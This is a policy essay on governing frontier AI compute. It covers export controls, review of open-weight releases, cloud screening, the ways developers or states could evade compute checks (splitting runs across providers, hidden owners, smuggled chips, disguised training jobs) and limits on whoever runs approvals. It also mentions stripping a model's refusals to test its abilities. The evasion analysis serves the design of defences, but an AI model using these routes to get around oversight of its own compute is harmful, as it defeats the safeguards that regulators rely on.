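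China has proposed going further. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) describes draft export controls that could apply to models trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, models with at least 2 trillion parameters, and models among the world's top ten on certain rankings. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* reports the Commerce Ministry's concern that criminals could use such models against critical infrastructure. But the draft would also simplify procedures for open-source exports, for example through automatic licenses, so it may stop few releases. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies since 16 October, though it isn't clear what counts as exporting a model.

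A model's size is a poor test for such a review. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters and scores slightly higher on the index in Tom's Hardware than Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion. A reviewer should remove the new model's refusals, as a hostile user would, and then compare what it can do with what existing open models can do. This requires evidence of how much the model adds rather than proof that it is safe, though testers could still miss an ability.

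**Screening by cloud hosts** works best where the host offers the model as a ready-made service. The host knows which model is running and can filter requests, keep records and ban users, which restores much of the control lost when the weights are published. Mistral already requires companies that resell access to its model to get a separate license, and it could make such filters a condition of that license. Some customers also prefer vetted hosts. Airbnb says it runs its few Chinese models only through approved American providers, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*.

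A customer who rents bare machines is much harder to screen. Eight H100s at $2 an hour each cost $16 an hour, and that bill would not make the provider suspicious. Requiring an approved loading program for such rentals would extend the scheme from a few large companies to almost everyone who rents a GPU.

**Restricting privately owned chips** would reach the remaining users but would heavily burden other computer owners. Certificates in Nvidia's software wouldn't affect the Apple computer that ran Mistral Large 4. A law that covered every machine with enough memory would include workstations that people buy for film editing and engineering, and compression keeps lowering the amount needed. The benefit would also be limited, because one private computer running at 15 tokens a second can help one person plan an attack but can't run hundreds of agents at once. An attacker who wants that many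 will probably need to rent chips, and the provider would have some chance of noticing.

**Leaving weights free and improving defences** means accepting that dangerous abilities will spread and using the lag to prepare. AISI describes the lag as a window in which defenders with access to the best closed models can act first. The Firefox result suggests that one way to improve defences is to shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it. This approach is less reassuring outside cybersecurity, because a software company can sometimes send out a fix within days, whereas a new vaccine takes far longer.

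The most sensible policy is to review the few open models that would add a serious new ability, and to put filters at hosts that serve models to the public. Governments should leave privately owned chips alone and put the effort into defences. Most leading open models come from China, so a review required only by the United States would miss them. A review should also give defenders early access to the models it does cover. Mistral held back its weights for about three weeks to run safety tests and work with trusted partners and governments, according to Punto Informatico's *Mistral Large 4*. Three weeks may be enough for a browser maker to fix a flaw, but a hospital with old equipment would need much longer.

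## How the checks could be evaded, and what that would cost

Unlike someone running public weights, the developer of a new frontier model needs a large cluster. To evade the checks, the developer must hide who it is, how much compute it uses or what the compute is for, or get chips that no cooperating provider controls.

Heim and colleagues rate a provider's records by how easily a customer could falsify them. Names, billing addresses, card details and internet addresses are the easiest to falsify, because the customer supplies them. Customers can hardly alter the billing records of chips and hours, so these are the most reliable. Power and network readings fall in between, because a customer could change how a job behaves, but it would probably run more slowly. The provider should therefore start with the billing records and require the customer to prove whatever those records don't show.

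| Route | Check that should notice it | Cost to the evader | Gap that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concealed ownership | Ownership checks on large accounts | Fees, delay and reliance on people who might talk | Control through loans or contracts |
| Dividing work among accounts or providers | Records shared between providers | Extra contracts and slower training | Accounts that nobody can connect |
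| Moving to another country | Export licenses that follow the chips | Low if capacity is for rent there | Countries outside the scheme |
| Owning chips | Sales records and power use | About $1 billion before the run starts | The owner reports on itself |
| Smuggling chips | Inspections and chip counts | Middlemen, delay and risk of prosecution | Chips that leave before inspectors arrive |
| Misdescribing a job | Comparison of the declaration with the bill and measurements | Lost performance and a larger bill | Different uses that look alike from outside |
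| Training across distant sites | Network traffic and shared records | Idle chips or a weaker model | Private links between one company's sites |

### Hidden owners and the Megaspeed case

The best-documented test of ownership checks is the case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that supplied Nvidia computing power in Southeast Asia. *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI* (Shilov) traces Megaspeed to 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company with state investors that created an offshore unit in Singapore in 2023.

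One of Megaspeed's largest customers was Apex Enterprise Solutions, also registered in Singapore. The Straits Times' *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks* reports from company records that Apex belongs to a Cayman Islands company and ultimately to Alibaba. A check of Apex's registration alone would have missed the link to Alibaba, which an ownership check would have found. Owning Apex through a Cayman Islands company wouldn't avoid the remote access rule either, because the rule depends on where the ultimate parent has its headquarters.

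Ownership records don't show every kind of influence. In June 2024 Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary pledged equipment and intellectual property to Apex as security for a contract. CNA's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed over Nvidia scandal* cites an unnamed person who said that Apex had paid Megaspeed and other companies about $4.2 billion in advance, and that such arrangements are common in the industry. These arrangements may be ordinary finance, but a check limited to shareholders would miss a customer with a claim on the equipment. For very large accounts, Heim and colleagues suggest adopting the enhanced checks that banks use, which can include commissioning an intelligence report on the client and its owners.

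Reuters reviewed 110 of Megaspeed's internal contract approvals from 2024 and 2025, totaling $13.3 billion, according to AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026). According to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026), the total mixes contracts, deposits, loans and linked transactions, so it isn't the value of the chips. The records also include about $300 million in agreements between Megaspeed's own subsidiaries.

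Apex's order for 440 systems with Nvidia's Blackwell chips came to $1.52 billion, or about $3.45 million each, which suggests that each system was a whole rack. If each rack held 72 B200 chips, it would have a TPP of about 2.6 million by National Law Review's figures, and the order would total roughly 1.14 billion TPP, 95 times the threshold in the remote access rule.

The records don't show who used the computing power or whether any hardware reached China. This matters because renting chips abroad is different from smuggling them. Washington allowed the rentals for years, according to Hindustan Times' *US blacklists Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary over suspected AI chip smuggling links*. The Commerce Department now cites a "significant risk" that Apex is or could become involved in smuggling, but it is unclear which findings led to that judgement. Alibaba and Megaspeed both deny wrongdoing.

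American officials suspected Megaspeed early but were slow to act. According to the official account in Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*, the Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024, after its monitoring systems picked up signs of possible diversion. It asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and American and Singaporean officials inspected the company. The United States didn't put Megaspeed and Apex on its trade blacklist until 23 November 2026, and the official account included no announcement of criminal charges against Megaspeed. A chip seller can cut off a suspicious customer within weeks, so the scheme shouldn't require a finished investigation before every refusal.

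### Dividing work among providers

A developer could rent 8,000 H100s from each of five cloud companies for 90 days. At 40% utilisation, each provider would supply about 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a quarter of the American training threshold. Together they would supply 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which exceeds it. All five bills would be accurate, but no provider would have reason to think that its customer could exceed the threshold.

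Heim and colleagues compare splitting compute among providers to "structuring" in banking, where a criminal breaks up a large payment to stay below the amount a bank must report. They conclude that providers' reports need a common format and that someone has to add them up. A shared register could hold the customer's ultimate owner, the type of chip, the chip-hours and the dates, but nothing about code or data. When an owner's total passed the threshold, the register would alert the providers, who could ask what the chips were for. The total would still give only an upper limit on the compute used in any single run.

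The register's reporting threshold has to be well below the training threshold. If providers reported every customer above 10²⁵ FLOP, someone planning a run of 10²⁶ would have to split it across more than ten accounts to stay out of the register entirely. The owners of those accounts would also have to be impossible to link to one another, so the register depends on reliable checks of who owns each account.

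The remote access rule's clause on linked data centers addresses part of this problem by counting connected sites together. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing that serves Chinese customers from the rest. An operator that really did this might escape the combined count, but its customers could no longer use the sites as one cluster, so the clause would still have achieved much of its purpose.

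The rule does much less about unrelated operators. In principle, 43 of them could each rent 757 H100s to the same Chinese company, which would then have enough chips for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. If the company connected the sites itself, they might count as linked, but the operators would not necessarily know about each other, and the rule creates no register where they could check. WilmerHale points out that the rule also lets BIS notify individual companies that they need a license for particular customers or destinations. BIS could use this power case by case, but it would first have to find the customer.

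### Training across distant sites

Those 43 groups of chips would also have to work on one model. Suppose the model has 400 billion weights and the sites exchange a two-byte correction for each of them after every round of training:

400 × 10⁹ × 2 = 800 × 10⁹ bytes, or 800 GB

A link of 100 gigabits per second carries 12.5 GB a second, so one exchange takes 64 seconds. If the arithmetic for each round takes 10 seconds, the chips are idle most of the time. Developers can reduce this idle time by having the sites exchange data less often. With one exchange every 50 rounds, the chips would be idle only about 11% of the time, but the sites' copies of the model would diverge between exchanges, which can make the finished model worse.

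Public projects show that training can be split across sites at a modest scale. Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion weights published in March 2026, was trained over the internet on about 1.1 trillion tokens. At six operations per weight per token, its training took about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, about a twentieth of the EU threshold and less than a two-hundredth of the American one. A large company with fast private links can do far more. OpenAI said in February 2025 that it had trained GPT-4.5 across several data centers at once, though it didn't publish the amount of compute.

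A frontier run therefore no longer has to take place in one building, although Heim and colleagues assumed in 2024 that it did. But dividing a run gives providers a new sign to look for, because each part would send and receive large amounts of data at regular intervals for weeks. An ordinary training cluster exchanges little data with the outside world. The provider at each site could see the traffic without reading the data. The law should count all the parts as one run, or a company could stay below a training threshold by splitting a run among more buildings.

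### Moving the job or buying the chips

Moving a computing job abroad costs little, because the engineers can stay where they are. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that developers could rent capacity in another jurisdiction to get around checks that depend on where the chips are. Export controls partly address this, since they apply to American chips in any country. But the remote access rule screens customers by nationality, so it wouldn't normally stop a British developer from moving its computing to a lenient country to avoid safety checks. Heim and colleagues therefore expect their scheme to succeed only if many countries adopt it.

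A developer that owns its chips doesn't need an outside provider. At an assumed $30,000 each, 32,500 H100s would cost about $975 million, not including the building and power supply. Renting them for 90 days would cost about $140 million. The owner can reuse the chips, so this comparison suits a single run better than year-round training. A large company or a government could afford either option, but few criminals could.

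A cluster of that size is hard to hide. It would draw about 45 megawatts, at roughly 1.4 kilowatts per chip including cooling and other equipment. National Law Review notes that BIS guidance from May 2025 told exporters to look closely at data centers above 10 megawatts. The checks are weaker after the sale because nobody outside the company can then refuse it anything, so its reports on its own jobs would need outside inspection.

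### Smuggled chips

Official figures on smuggling include only the cases that investigators found. According to Business Today, the US government has charged 17 people in six investigations under the Trump administration, over semiconductors allegedly worth billions of dollars. In Singapore, prosecutors charged a company director over the purchase of 917 servers in 41 transactions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. If each server held eight H100s, the 7,336 chips could perform about 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days, enough for a training run above the EU threshold. The charges are unproven, and they don't establish that the servers went to China.

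The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. A developer with 10,000 chips could not complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, but one that collected 140,000 in one place could complete four such runs at once. The smuggled chips are probably spread among many buyers, which makes them more useful for inference and smaller training runs.

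Finding an American chip in use by a Chinese company doesn't prove that someone smuggled it. Tom's Hardware mentions that Nvidia's B300 chips were found in a data center used by China Telecom, but doesn't say where the data center is. If it is outside China, the company may have rented the chips. If it is inside China, whether the chips could have been sold there legally depends on their type, because the Bureau of Industry and Security has reviewed applications to sell certain advanced chips in China case by case since January 2026.

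The most direct check is to count the chips where they are supposed to be and compare the count with the seller's records. Malaysia is examining whether Megaspeed's subsidiary there re-exported any of the hardware it had imported. After months, officials still didn't know, though the prime minister said there was no evidence that any had left. Megaspeed has hired an American law firm to inventory its GPUs. A government could require regular counts from the day of delivery, which would be much easier than reconstructing two years of shipments.

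### Chips made in China

China doesn't need an American license for chips it designs and makes without American technology. Alibaba is counting on its increasingly sophisticated in-house chips to make up for the loss of remote access, according to The Business Times' *US blacklists Alibaba-owned company in setback to AI ambitions*. The rule also makes it harder for foreign factories to produce advanced chips for Chinese designers, as National Law Review explains, but it can't prevent production inside China.

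In June 2025 the head of BIS told Congress that he expected the Chinese company Huawei to make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. If each did half the work of an H100, about 65,000 of them could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. About a third of that maximum would therefore have been enough for one run at the American threshold, provided that the chips worked well together and weren't needed for anything else. His estimate is more than a year old, and China is trying to increase production.

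American restrictions can therefore make frontier training in China slower and more expensive, but probably can't stop it. A safety scheme would need China's cooperation to cover these chips.

### Misdescribing a job

A customer could admit to renting a large cluster but lie about its use. Detecting this with the classifiers discussed earlier would be harder than in the published experiments, where nobody was trying to avoid detection. Heim and colleagues expect more customers to try this as frontier models become more profitable and more useful to criminals.

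Disguising a training run slows it down, so the customer has to buy more chip time. If the disguise cuts the speed of a 90-day run by 20%, the run takes 112.5 days and the bill rises from $140 million to $175 million. The disguise makes the readings less reliable, but it also adds to the chip-hours, which the customer can't falsify. A provider doesn't need a very good classifier if it asks why a supposed rendering job needs 32,500 linked chips for almost four months.

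Different uses of similar size, such as a permitted recommender system and a language model, are harder to tell apart. Heim and colleagues suggest spot checks for less risky customers and continuous monitoring for riskier ones. The UN Scientific Advisory Board also lists whistleblower protection among the ways to verify what a developer does. Such protection costs little and could work well against a company, because many employees would have to know that the company had misdescribed a frontier training run. It would be less effective in a country that punishes people for talking to foreign inspectors.

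### What an imperfect barrier is worth

In the forum discussions, supporters of strict controls argue that an imperfect barrier is better than none. Whether they are right depends on the barrier's purpose. The UN Scientific Advisory Board distinguishes between detecting violations, deterring them, and letting honest parties show that they comply. A check can serve any of these purposes even if it fails to stop a determined evader.

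Deterrence depends on both the chance of getting caught and the penalty. If a company would gain $50 million by avoiding the checks and has a 20% chance of getting caught, the penalty must exceed $250 million for evasion to lose money on average. The Commerce Department claims an 18-fold rise in its export penalties over the Biden administration. Larger penalties help, but they don't show what share of violators the department catches.

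| Actor | What is most likely to deter it | Likely result if it tries anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Established AI company | Billing records, whistleblowers and the loss of future chips | Discovery, often before the run ends |
| Small company or middleman | Ownership checks and refusal by chip sellers | Delay and higher costs |
| Criminal group | The price of a large cluster and identity checks | No frontier run, but small jobs continue |
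| Company with a rival state's support | Blacklisting, if it needs American technology | Delay and some visibility |
| Government with its own chips | Little, without an agreement that allows inspection | Perhaps visibility through power use |

The forum argument is convincing for checks on very large rentals. Providers already keep the billing records, few honest customers would notice the checks, and an evader would have to accept a slower or more expensive run. The argument is much weaker for controls on every privately owned GPU, which would burden millions of people and barely affect a government with its own chip factories.

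Egan and Heim warned that a barrier can also make matters worse by moving activity where officials cannot see it. A Chinese company that rents American chips in Malaysia leaves bills, contracts and network data with a provider that officials can question. If the company moves to Chinese chips at home, officials lose those records. That loss may be worth accepting if the move sets the company back a year, but not a few weeks.

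Better hardware might eventually allow rival governments to check each other. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports that the most optimistic experts expect the hardware to be produced at scale within two years, at a cost of tens of millions of dollars, while the most pessimistic think this is impossible. Until someone settles the question, a government should treat the time it gains over a rival state as temporary and decide in advance how to use it, for instance to fix software flaws that the rival's next model could exploit.

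## Choosing who runs the scheme and limiting their power

Whoever runs these checks can stop a company from training a model or selling it. That power could go to the cloud companies, the chipmaker, a national government, licensed private auditors or an international body.

| Operator | What it can see | What it gains from a refusal | Whom it answers to | If it fails or someone captures it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
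| Cloud companies | Their own customers' identities, bills, power use and traffic | A lost sale, but also a weaker rival if the customer competes with them | Shareholders | Customers can try another provider |
| Chipmaker | Sales records and whatever its chips report | An advantage for businesses it owns or backs | Shareholders | Everyone who uses its chips suffers |
| National government | Whatever the law lets officials demand, plus intelligence | Leverage over companies and other countries | Voters, legislators and courts | Nobody in the country has an alternative |
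| Licensed auditors | What a developer must show them | Little, and a strict auditor may lose clients | The licensing agency, and clients if they pay | The agency can replace one firm with another |
| International body | What member states open to it | No profit, though a member might slow a rival | Member states | Members stop trusting it, or leave |

### Cloud companies

Cloud companies already have the billing records and can close accounts, so they have to do part of the work whoever runs the scheme. TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026) reports Synergy Research Group's estimates that Amazon Web Services (AWS) had 26% of the world market for cloud infrastructure, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%. A customer refused by all three would have to turn to the companies that share the other 39%, many of which are too small to offer 30,000 linked chips.

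The big three also compete with their customers. Google develops the Gemini models. Microsoft held roughly 27% of OpenAI after that company restructured in October 2025, and Amazon and Google have each invested billions of dollars in Anthropic. Developers have also become cloud companies. ChannelNews' *Le marché du cloud bondit de 55% au troisième trimestre* (2026) lists SpaceX/xAI with 3% of the market and Anthropic with 2%.

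These stakes can outweigh the money a provider loses by turning a customer away. A 90-day training run at the American threshold brings in about $140 million in rent. If the provider owned 27% of a competing developer, refusing the run would pay off once it raised that developer's value by about $520 million, a small change for a company worth hundreds of billions.

A refusal does more harm when the customer can't easily move to another cloud provider, and European officials think many can't. In June 2026 the European Commission took the preliminary view that AWS and Microsoft Azure should count as "gatekeepers" under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on dominant online platforms. The Brussels Times' *EU warns Amazon, Microsoft cloud dominance could hamper competition* reports that the Commission pointed to high switching costs and found that AI tools and partnerships had become decisive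 in customers' choice of cloud. The two providers together have 55% of the European market, according to TechRadar's *Amazon and Microsoft might soon be forced to significantly change the way* (2026).

EU law would limit how far Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud units could favour their own products if the European Commission named them gatekeepers. CNA's *Amazon, Microsoft cloud units to fall under new onerous Big Tech gatekeeper* reports that, as of 30 November, the Commission was close to naming both but had not made its final decision. In ITPro's *AWS says cloud market gatekeeper designation risks ‘deterring European investment and innovation’*, Amazon objects that customers have more choice and lower prices than ever, and that another EU law already regulates clouds. Microsoft complains that the Commission is ignoring Google's growth.

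Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has chosen not to open a formal cloud investigation but may still do so. The Indian Express' *UK competition regulator targets Microsoft’s business software grip* reports that Amazon and Microsoft have dropped data transfer fees for customers who switch and begun connecting their data centers with rivals'. The CMA wants them to do more. It is also examining whether Microsoft's software licenses restrict customers' choice of cloud, as part of a wider case that it must decide by 13 February 2027, according to the CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026).

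### Nvidia and Hugging Face

A chipmaker could enforce approvals on machines that no cloud company controls. Nvidia is the obvious candidate. It has more than half the market for data-center GPUs, according to The Indian Express's *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026). In September 2026 it agreed to buy Hugging Face, which hosts over three million open-weight models and has 18 million users.

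Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face hasn't closed. Mint's *What would Jensen Huang’s Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI* (2026) reported in November that it was still due to close in the first half of 2027, although Huang had just resigned as Nvidia's chief executive. US Justice Department officials have asked whether the purchase would give Nvidia a basic distribution point for AI, according to NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. They are also looking into Nvidia's investments and whether it has pressured its customers. The inquiry may end without action.

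When Nvidia announced the deal, Huang promised that Hugging Face would keep supporting models from every developer and that users wouldn't need Nvidia chips. Critics replied that Nvidia could still make models on the site run fastest on its own hardware. Delangue of Hugging Face once had similar worries. Lilly (2026) recalls in *It's Official* that Delangue turned down $500 million from Nvidia in 2025 and has called concentration of power the biggest risk in AI.

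If Nvidia also issued model certificates, it could influence where people find a model and how fast it runs, and decide whether it runs at all. It would be judging OpenAI and Anthropic, both of which it has a financial interest in. Its pledge of neutrality covers Hugging Face and would be hard for outsiders to enforce.

Nvidia's contacts with officials are another reason for caution. The New York Times' *Commerce Dept. Chip Inquiry Was Halted After Nvidia Intervention* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department's investigation of Megaspeed moved to the Justice Department after a top Nvidia executive approached Commerce officials. This doesn't prove the approach caused the move, and the government later blacklisted Megaspeed. But Nvidia had sold chips to Megaspeed, and a company in that position shouldn't also decide which customers pass the checks.

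### How fees and delays shut out rivals

Apple's dispute with Epic Games, the maker of the game Fortnite, shows how a gatekeeper can use a fee to make a developer's right almost worthless. Apple takes a standard 30% of purchases inside apps. After a US court ordered it to let developers link to payment pages outside the app, it charged 27% on those purchases. On a $10 sale, that saved the developer 30 cents, about what a card company might charge to process the payment.

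In April 2025 the court found Apple in contempt for willfully violating the order and banned the new commission, as Mondaq's *Update Your App* (2026) explains. An appeals court upheld most of that decision in December but said Apple could charge a fee closer to its actual costs. Apple has since proposed 15% for standard apps and 5% for small businesses, according to ETV Bharat's *Epic's App Store Battles Continue As Google Faces New Order* (2026).

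The Supreme Court will hear the case on 11 January 2027, according to Indie Tooling's *Apple's link-out fee is at the Supreme Court. Run your numbers* (2026). It will consider only whether a court can hold a company in contempt for violating the "spirit" of an order. *DOJ Partially Backs Apple In Epic High Court Contempt Case* (Koenig, 2026) reports that the Justice Department has sided with Apple on the 27% commission but with Epic on other parts of the ruling. Epic began the dispute in 2020, and a start-up that an AI approver treated unfairly probably couldn't wait six years for an answer.

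Under the 2025 forum plan, the chipmaker's commission of up to 30% could also shut out rivals. Suppose an AI company sells a service for $100 that costs $75 to run. A 30% commission would turn its $25 profit into a $5 loss. A competitor owned by the chipmaker could keep charging $100, since its commission would stay within the same corporate group.

Delay can have the same effect without any fee. In May 2025 Apple told Epic that it wouldn't act on Fortnite's application to return to the US store until the appeals court had ruled on Apple's request to suspend the contempt order. Apple approved the game only after the trial judge demanded an explanation. AI developers have even less time to spare. If a new model would lead its competitors for four months, a two-month review would use up half of that lead.

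Small obstacles can also add up. Google lost its own case against Epic when a jury found that it had monopolised the distribution of Android apps. ETV Bharat reports that in August 2026 the judge ordered Google to remove unnecessary steps from the installation of rival app stores, such as a "view" button that users had to press first. An AI approver could create similar obstacles by asking for one more test, or by restarting the review each time the developer answered a question.

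Regulators can step in, but usually after the damage has begun. The European Commission fined Apple €500 million in April 2025 for restricting what developers could tell users about cheaper offers elsewhere. Britain brought Apple's and Google's mobile platforms under special competition rules that October, 17 years after both stores opened. Keeping the approver out of the AI business from the start would be safer.

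### Political misuse

A government can use approvals to reward and punish companies, even though it doesn't sell a competing model. RUSI places the suspension of Fable 5 in the context of a longer conflict between Washington and Anthropic. The company had argued with the Defense Department over the use of AI models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The government then designated it a "supply chain risk", and Anthropic sued.

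RUSI sees a pattern of the US government asserting control over AI through economic coercion, with little regulation. Officials gave a security reason for suspending Fable 5, and RUSI offers no proof that they were retaliating for the earlier dispute. But because the order didn't explain the security concern, outsiders couldn't rule out retaliation.

Without shared standards, each developer has to negotiate with the government alone. RUSI thinks this makes companies easier to capture, because a company that officials have just labelled a risk can't easily refuse a "voluntary" request. Officials can also offer favours, and a developer that gives American agencies early access to its models may find it easier to win government contracts.

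The government's investments could make this worse, because a government that owned part of one developer could profit from refusing another. RUSI reports that President Trump and other officials favour taking stakes in AI companies, after the government's deal for a 10% stake in the chipmaker Intel.

Foreign users have the least protection. They lost Fable 5 overnight because of a decision they had no vote on. RUSI expects such episodes to push other countries towards building their own models or adopting Chinese open-weight ones. Refusals that look political therefore make it harder to recruit the countries the scheme needs.

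### The power that laboratories already have

Keeping governments out would leave the decisions with a few companies. RUSI describes how the leading laboratories set their own levels of access case by case, and some security researchers don't know what kind of access they have received. OpenAI chose who could use GPT-6 Astra's most dangerous features. A laboratory's executives answer mainly to investors, and a researcher they turn down usually has no appeal. On this view, a public approver would check the power that companies already hold.

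This is a good argument for having someone outside the laboratories review their decisions, but a weaker one for giving a single office control over all of them. A customer turned away by OpenAI can try Anthropic or download an open-weight model, but if a national approver refuses a model, nobody in the country can legally run it in a cloud. Whether a public approver would be an improvement depends on how narrow its powers are and whether someone independent can overrule it.

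### Belfield's plan for an international agency

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes building international control on top of national rules. At first, developers would only have to notify their government before a frontier training run. Later they would also have to submit a risk assessment, and eventually get permission. Security requirements would become stricter over time.

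Auditors would receive anonymised reports on how the largest data centers use their chips. They could also send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that answered late might be busy with an undeclared run. Regulators could block the release of a model unless independent tests showed it was acceptably safe.

An International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would harmonise and monitor these national systems. It would grow out of the existing network of government AI safety institutes. The institutes would first test frontier models and agree on common safeguards, then begin to monitor compliance and try out inspections of data centers. The agency would also support research and help spread the benefits of AI.

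Countries would have a strong reason to join, because under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, only those with a system certified by the agency could import the most advanced chips. Belfield thinks this would be easier to enforce than controls on nuclear technology because the supply chain is more concentrated. Each item that the Nuclear Suppliers Group restricts has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three.

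The agency would mostly judge governments and leave decisions about companies to national regulators. That division is sensible, because an international body would struggle to handle individual applications quickly. But the most important suppliers are in the United States and allied countries, which would have great influence over whom the agency certified. China, whose membership matters most, can also make some of its own chips, so the offer of imports is less attractive to it.

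Belfield argues that his fourth institution, a joint frontier project of the United States, its allies and private companies, could be safer and more legitimate than separate projects run by technology giants or individual states. It might be, but it would also put even more of the world's AI development under one management, and governments that ran the project would have to regulate themselves.

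The plan assumes that frontier training keeps growing. Belfield estimated that a run in 2030 could use 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP and five gigawatts of power, which very few companies could pay for. He accepted that the case for his institutions would be much weaker if developers needed less compute or could spread training across distant sites. The plan also lost its American starting point when Executive Order 14110 was revoked. Belfield expected the work to take years or decades, so national operators would have to come first.

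### Dividing the work

No operator in the table is suited to every task, so a government should divide the work. Compute providers would check customers, measure jobs and carry out refusals. Licensed auditors would inspect security and test models. A national agency would publish the criteria, license the auditors and make the decisions, and an independent tribunal would hear appeals. The chipmaker would supply sales records and the keys for attestation but would have no say in decisions.

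Auditors need protection from the companies they examine. If a developer chooses and pays its auditor, a strict firm will lose business to a lenient one. The agency could assign auditors at random and pay them from a levy on large developers. Using auditors may also give the scheme better information. RUSI notes that laboratories are reluctant to open their models to the EU's AI Office because it is a regulator, and they might be more open with testers who can't fine them. The license would have to define how much access an auditor gets, since the EU's code of practice asks only for "appropriate access".

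This arrangement makes abuse harder to hide, because an agency that wanted to punish a developer would have to ignore an auditor's written findings, which the tribunal could read. But each handover takes time, and each additional organisation can leak secrets.

### Limits on the operator

The objections to Apple, Nvidia and Washington lead to seven requirements, each with a price.

| Requirement | What it prevents | Cost in speed or secrecy |
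|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Rules that change with the applicant | Developers may train models to pass, and attackers learn what officials fear |
| Deadlines | Delay as a hidden refusal | Testers may miss an ability that takes longer to find |
| Written reasons for refusal | Excuses and unexplained orders | Extra days of work, and a risk of revealing a weakness |
| Appeal | A mistaken or political decision that nobody can overturn | Weeks of delay, and more people who see secret evidence |
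| Several certifiers | Dependence on one lenient or hostile reviewer | More people who handle weights, and extra work to keep standards equal |
| Separation from competing businesses | Refusals that protect the operator's own products | Slower reviews at first, because many experts work for the excluded companies |
| Expiry dates | Emergency powers that become permanent | Repeated reviews, and a risk that a justified ban lapses |

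**Published criteria** could state which abilities the agency tests for and what score would lead to restrictions, while the agency keeps the individual tasks secret and replaces them regularly. This would reveal more than a classified threshold, but it would let developers plan ahead.

**Deadlines** need a rule for what happens when the agency misses one. Automatic approval could release a dangerous model, while automatic refusal would reward the agency for being slow. A better default would be a limited release to vetted users until the agency decides. Suppose the agency has 5 days to check that an application is complete, 30 days for tests and 10 days to decide. Those 45 days would use up more than a third of a four-month lead, unless the developer applied while still running its own tests. RUSI asks whether a cyber review really needs the 30 days of early access in the June 2026 executive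 order, or whether that was "simply the period that proved negotiable". The agency should likewise have to justify the length of its own review.

**Giving reasons and hearing appeals** can expose what the agency wants to hide, such as a working jailbreak. The agency could give the developer and the tribunal the full reasons and publish a shorter version. Tribunal members would need security clearance and technical staff. The law would have to create the right to reasons and an appeal explicitly, since BIS's export rules are exempt from much ordinary judicial review. A refusal issued before release should normally stand during an appeal, because the developer loses time but the public stays safe.

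**Separation** should cover investments as well as ownership. That rule would bar Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia from making approval decisions, although their engineers could still advise the agency in public. The agency should charge a fixed fee to cover the cost of a review rather than a share of sales, much as the appeals court wanted Apple's commission to reflect its costs.

**Expiry dates** matter most for emergency orders. If suspensions lapsed after 14 days unless the tribunal extended them, officials would have had to justify the order against Fable 5 to the tribunal to keep it in force past 26 June 2026. Instead, they kept it until 30 June without having to justify it. A longer limit would suit the agency's ordinary powers. If the law creating those powers expired after five years, legislators would have to review the agency's record before renewing them, though companies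 would face some uncertainty as the date approached.

RUSI acknowledges that standards for all this could take years to write. It suggests agreeing first on a shared vocabulary, minimum disclosure rules and published criteria for what triggers a review, and writing formal standards later. A government could therefore start with written reasons and expiry dates, which need no new technical standards, and license its first auditors once it knows what they should test.
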